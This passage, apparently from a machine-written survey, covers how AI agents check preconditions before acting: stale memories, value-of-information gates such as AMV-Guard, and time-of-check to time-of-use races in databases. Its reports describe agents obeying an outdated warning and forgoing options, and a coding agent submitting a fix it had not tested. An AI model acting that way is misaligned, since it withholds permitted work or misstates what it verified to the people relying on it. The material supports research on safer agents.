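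| PreAct | Before each replayed action | A model, from one successful run | Elements on the live screen | The full agent takes over | AndroidWorld: 0.67 of 15 tasks from the screen checks |
| Neuro-symbolic check | Before each step that changes something | Authors of the criteria, and a model that explains the steps | The live screen and completed steps | An agent or a person takes over, or the program is repaired | No gain in completed tasks reported; it caught 7 or 18 of 24 bad actions |

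### Which designs would catch a condition nobody wrote down?

The March runbook omitted the condition that db-2 had to be a replica. To catch this, an agent has to identify the condition itself and then check db-2's role.

ACCORD has the best chance because its prompt tells the grounding agent to look for any state that a write depends on, such as an empty cart before checkout, and to check it with a read. A model with knowledge of databases could well check whether db-2 is the primary, but if it misses that condition, the restart will go ahead.

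The openJiuwen gate could also query the server, provided the failover had already happened. But its probes focus on what is in the task description, and the alert was about a replication delay. The gate would have to find db-2 in the runbook and then treat the runbook's assumption about it as unverified.

The Verify-Backtrack Loop can identify an unwritten prerequisite, but would probably miss this one unless the agent had already seen db-2's role. PreAct's conditions come from a past run. If that run was in March on a page showing the word "replica", the stored program might require that word and stop when it was missing. If the page showed only the server's name and a restart button, the screen would look the same after the failover.

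The neuro-symbolic check has a similar limit. It could notice a warning on the screen that nobody had anticipated, but not a role that the screen doesn't show. Suh and colleagues note that writes sent directly to another program leave nothing on the screen to check, and so need a separate safeguard. A restart command sent straight to db-2 would be such a write.

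## When is a check worth its cost?

ACCORD's grounding agent inspects every write, even when little is at stake. Each inspection takes time and model calls, so anyone who deploys such a system has to decide which writes can go ahead unchecked.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as how trustworthy the stored information is. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. The address came from the user, nothing contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the agent is sending routine printed papers, it should use the address without checking, because checking would be more trouble than occasionally losing an envelope. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and hold the parcel if it can't. The memory's age, source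 and confidence are the same in both cases, so a score based on them alone can't distinguish between the two.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two narrower kinds of memory among the relevant ones that retrieval returns. A memory is action-supporting if it supports a precondition of the proposed action. An action-supporting memory is also critical if an error in it would materially change the cost of going ahead.

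Suppose an agent is sending a customer two parcels, only one of which is valuable. A note that the customer likes updates by email is relevant to both shipments, but neither depends on it. Both depend on the address, but it is critical only for the valuable parcel, so the agent should check the address before sending that one.

### Proceed, check or decline

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an item's address is wrong. Not sending the item costs £10 in delay. A check costs £1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Let θ be the cost of sending the item to the wrong address.

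Without a check, sending has an expected cost of 0.2θ and declining costs £10, so the agent should send if θ is below £50. A check confirms the address with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it does, the chance that the address is wrong falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 2.7%. The check contradicts the address with probability 0.26, in which case the chance that the address is wrong rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

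Weighted by how often each result occurs, these two figures average 20%, the same as before the check. If the agent would send the item whatever the result, the check therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged and wastes £1. A check has value only if some result would change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues take this principle from Ronald Howard's work on the value of information in the 1960s. For a single check, it gives

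$$\text{value} = \min(\theta p, \kappa) - \bigl[\,c + \pi \min(\theta p^{+}, \kappa) + (1-\pi)\min(\theta p^{-}, \kappa)\,\bigr]$$

where *p* is the chance of an error before the check, *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the chances after a confirming and a contradicting result, π is the probability of confirmation, κ is the cost of declining and *c* is the cost of the check.

If the agent sends after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction, its expected cost is

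$$1 + 0.02\,\theta + 0.26 \times 10 = 3.6 + 0.02\,\theta.$$

Checking is cheaper than sending without checking when 3.6 + 0.02θ < 0.2θ, which means θ > 20. It is cheaper than declining when 3.6 + 0.02θ < 10, which means θ < 320. The agent should therefore send without checking when θ is below £20, check when it is between £20 and £320, and decline without checking when it is above £320. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

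| Cost of a wrong address | Send unchecked | Check, then decide | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.00 | £3.00 | £10.00 | Send |
| £100 | £20.00 | £5.60 | £10.00 | Check |
| £1,000 | £200.00 | £11.00 | £10.00 | Decline |

Higher stakes don't always make a check worthwhile. In the last row, at £1,000, even a confirmed address carries an expected loss of £27, more than the cost of declining. The agent would decline after either result, so it can skip the check and save £1.

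This upper limit exists only because the check is imperfect. A perfect check at the same price would be worth making whenever an error would cost more than £15. The limit also assumes that only one check is available. If the agent can make a second check whose errors are independent of the first, and sends only when both confirm the address, the expected cost at £1,000 falls to £7.24, so making two checks is worthwhile even though making one is not. The errors may not be independent, though, because two customer databases may have copied the same old address.

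Under this rule, unlike KUPAS MASTER's, an agent may act on an unknown mandatory condition if a mistake would be cheap.

### AMV-Guard

AMV-Guard is a gate that applies this rule to each proposed write. A language model and a set of rules list the write's preconditions and link them to stored memories. A small statistical model then estimates the chance that each memory is wrong, using features such as its age, source and any contradictions. The gate makes the check with the highest value, updates its estimates and decides again. If no single check is worth making, it looks for a check that would be worthwhile if followed by a second. In development tests, removing this last step reduced the share of safe actions the gate let through from 100% to 17.0%.

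Wang and colleagues tested the gate on ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone's messages and settings. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small and now outdated open model. In each case, the agent first stored facts it had observed. The researchers then usually changed something without telling the agent, before it proposed a write from memory. AMV-Static has the same information as AMV-Guard but chooses its checks in advance.

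| Method | Average cost of checks | Gate let a harmful action through | Gate let some action through | Tasks completed | Harm from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| All available checks | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| AMV-Static | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard's checks had a 33.9% lower total cost than AMV-Static's, and neither method let a harmful action through. The method that made every check was less safe, because it then acted without assessing the remaining risk.

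AMV-Guard let an action through in only 44.17% of cases, but two thirds of the agent's original proposals were harmful, and it let through all of the safe ones. The rest of the 44.17% were revised proposals. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished without a further write after receiving the evidence, and in the remaining 24.00% the gate declined.

The two measures of harm differ because the gate tests whether a proposed action's preconditions hold, not whether the agent chose the right action. In 40 of the 640 test cases, the agent had misunderstood the request or picked the wrong action from the start. The gate's score excludes these cases, but the measure of harm from any cause includes them. That second measure is 7.03%, or 45 cases, so at least five had another cause, probably revised proposals, since the gate's score counts only the original ones.

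The gate's perfect score also depended on familiar tools. When Wang and colleagues tried new kinds of tools, new data formats and free-form text, the gate missed 4 to 8% of the critical preconditions and let harmful actions through in 8.23 to 15.19% of cases.

Someone also has to decide how serious each mistake would be. In one experiment, the researchers kept the action and the memories the same and changed only this setting. AMV-Guard checked in 0% of cases at the low setting, 15.8% at the medium setting and 62.8% at the high setting. Harmful actions went through in 64.2% of cases at the medium setting and 0% at the high one, so a designer who underestimates how serious a mistake would be loses most of the protection.

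Saving on checks was less attractive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model. AMV-Guard spent 58.9% less than AMV-Static, but it completed fewer tasks (70.16% versus 74.79%) and had a higher rate of harm from any cause (15.78% versus 14.27%).

The researchers also tested the decision rule, AMV-Guard, on AppWorld, with a single combined precondition and a single check for each write. Checks cost 21.3% less than with AMV-Static, but the agent completed 28.0% of its 200 runs, compared with 30.5% under AMV-Static, and harmful actions still got past the gate in 7.89% of cases. With no gate, the agent completed 35.5% of runs, 15 more than with AMV-Guard, but harm from any cause occurred in 19.5% of runs rather than 10.0%.

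### Which memories do agents choose to check?

AMV-Guard chooses the checks for the agent, whereas *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which checks agents choose when they can make only a few. In the main scenario, an agent responsible for a software company's growth inherits six one-line memories and may look up the original records behind two of them. According to one memory, a discount brought in new customers but hurt renewals and should not be repeated. In some runs, a newer record has withdrawn this warning, but the agent can discover this only by looking up that memory. Three days later, a competitor cuts its prices, and a discount becomes tempting.

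The main experiment used Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all since replaced. The agents looked up the warning's record in 20.1% of runs, less often than the 33.3% expected from a random choice. When a neutral remark replaced the warning in the same memory, they looked up the record in 66.9% of runs. Agents apparently see little reason to look further when a memory reads like a settled prohibition.

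When the warning was out of date, the agents' decisions still matched it in 116 of 150 runs. This fell to 5 of 150 when the researcher made the agents use one of the two lookups on that record. As in SafeActBench, the agents used the evidence well once they had it. They followed the newer version in all 32 runs where they chose to look up the record, but in only 2 of the 118 where they didn't look it up.

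Unlike the March runbook, which would make an agent too bold, the stale memory here made agents too cautious. Agents that are too cautious miss opportunities, as when coding agents left a partly fixed bug alone.

It is debatable whether the agents chose their lookups badly. None of them was planning a discount at that stage, so checking whether discounts were allowed may have seemed unlikely to change anything. Nakayashiki doesn't claim that the choice was irrational on average. But a lookup can also be useful because it reopens an option the agent had rejected, and agents that check only the memories behind their current plan will miss such options.

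More lookups eventually solved the problem:

| Lookups allowed | Agents looked up the warning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the available options was enough for agents with only two lookups. In a version with three such memories, it raised the number of decisions that fitted the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to prefer the oldest memories made no difference. The successful instruction had an advantage, however, because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting option. In a store with dozens of valid limits, an agent could use up its lookups on those.

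Whether an agent follows an instruction about what to check can depend on the wording. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the agent had one lookup, and a line in its memory told it which record to verify first. Opus 5 ignored the line in all 40 runs when the line gave only the record's identifier, but followed it in all 40 when it instead described the record as one that could rule out a plan the agent wasn't currently considering. Adding the identifier to that description brought compliance back to zero. The GPT-5.6 models followed both forms. In a larger set of generated scenarios, adding the identifier lowered compliance by 82.3 points for Fable 5.1 but made little difference for GPT-6 Astra. A designer would therefore have to test the instruction again with each new model, or take the choice away from the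 agent. *ERRAND* (2026) takes the second approach, scoring each re-check by its value per action and running only those that score high enough.

### Checking only some steps

Coding agents can take dozens of steps on a task, and reviewing each one uses a lot of compute. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose which steps to review. The model scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the model picks the best one. This method ranks possible actions and doesn't test preconditions directly, but it also involves deciding when a check is worth running.

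The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to the agent alone. Newer versions have since replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model reviews every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
| A small untrained model reviews every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
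| SWE-Verifier reviews selected steps | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier reviewed fewer than 4% of steps. The savings over reviewing every step are clear, although the cost figures exclude the expense of running the small model. The gain over no review is less certain because it amounts to eight or nine tasks, and the unreviewed MiniMax agent's score varied by about 1.4 points between runs.

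Some forms of review lowered the agent's success rate. On a subset of 202 tasks, one trained version of the small model raised the rate from 68.48% to 72.28% when it reviewed 0.47% of steps, but lowered it to 67.16% when it reviewed all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to compare very different actions, while the agent's alternatives often differed only slightly. In another test, telling the MiniMax agent about the reviewer and asking it for varied proposals lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 70.2%, apparently because this disrupted its investigation of the bug.

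The choice of steps may also have mattered. Reviewing every fifth step gave 75.0%, while reviewing only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6%. Those were single runs, so the difference may be chance, but a mistake just before submission can break a working fix. Zou and colleagues describe four attempts to fix a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. Each time, the agent repaired the code and regenerated a file that the repair needed, and its checks passed. In two attempts, it then restored the old version of that file or left it out while tidying up, so it submitted a version it hadn't tested, which failed.

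### Changes between the check and the action

Other people and programs can also change a system after the agent has checked it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that for a browser agent, the gap between the check and the action can last several seconds while the model interprets the page and decides what to do next. If a person has to approve the action, the gap may last hours.

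One defence is to give each record a version number that rises with every change. The harness notes the number when the agent reads the record, and refuses the write if the number has changed. But many changes don't matter to the write. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an £80 refund that awaits approval under a limit of £100:

| Change during the wait | Is the refund still justified? | Response |
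|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| A correction shows the product had no defect | No | Reconsider |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block |

A version check would stop the refund in all five cases. The ATR system stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those affected by a change. It gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated only 15 situations, and its developers wrote the rules that defined the intended response.

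Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often different guards block safe writes. They set up 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access, in a PostgreSQL database and had another program change something just before each write.

| Guard | When it blocks the write | Blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe writes, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
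| None | Never | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check | The condition is false shortly before the write | 0% | 45.5% |
| System version | Anything it tracks has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Record version | This record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| Condition inside the write | The condition is false at the moment of writing | 0% | 0% |

The 80% and 100% depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. The separate check did no better than no check because the other program always made its change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, a separate check just before the write let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one of these tests, 66.0% of writes made without a check were unsafe. Checking as late as possible therefore removes most of the risk when changes come at random times.

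### Making the check part of the write

A database can close the gap by testing the condition and making the change in a single command. For the refund, an invented example might be:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 417 AND refunded = false AND version = 11;
```

If another worker has already refunded the order, no record matches and nothing changes. The last condition checks the version, and without it the refund could go ahead after a harmless change.

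The version check can still be useful, because it catches some changes that nobody thought to list. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers outside their written conditions, such as an approval that had expired. Checking only the written conditions missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself, but missed the two recorded in other tables, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete.

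A false block is often acceptable because the agent can read the record again and retry. Althoubi makes the same argument about false alarms on valid commands. But retrying is risky if the agent doesn't find out what changed. After justified blocks, small models proposed the unsafe write again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

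The harness also has to supply the version number itself. When the number came from the model's proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version.

Conditions that involve several tables need more care. Zheng and colleagues made the command that deletes a file check first for references to it, but the command still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same time. The database had evaluated the check before the other program's change became visible. The error disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so that one waited for the other. Locking raised the typical time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, so this kind of check adds almost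 no time within one database.

A database can't lock a record that belongs to another system. Lyu and colleagues note that if the refund limit is in a separate policy service, it can fall after the check without changing the order's version. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining a check and the action that depends on it into one tool, so that the model doesn't spend time reasoning between them. Such a tool could restart db-2 immediately after querying its role. A failover could still happen between the two steps, unless the tool could also make the failover software wait until the restart finished.

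Some effects cannot be undone if the check turns out to be wrong. *Atomix* (2026) notes that restoring an earlier checkpoint resets the agent's memory but does not reverse an email or a booking. *Cordon* (2026) delays external effects until it has validated the conditions for the whole task. This works for a confirmation email at the end of a job, but not when the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue.
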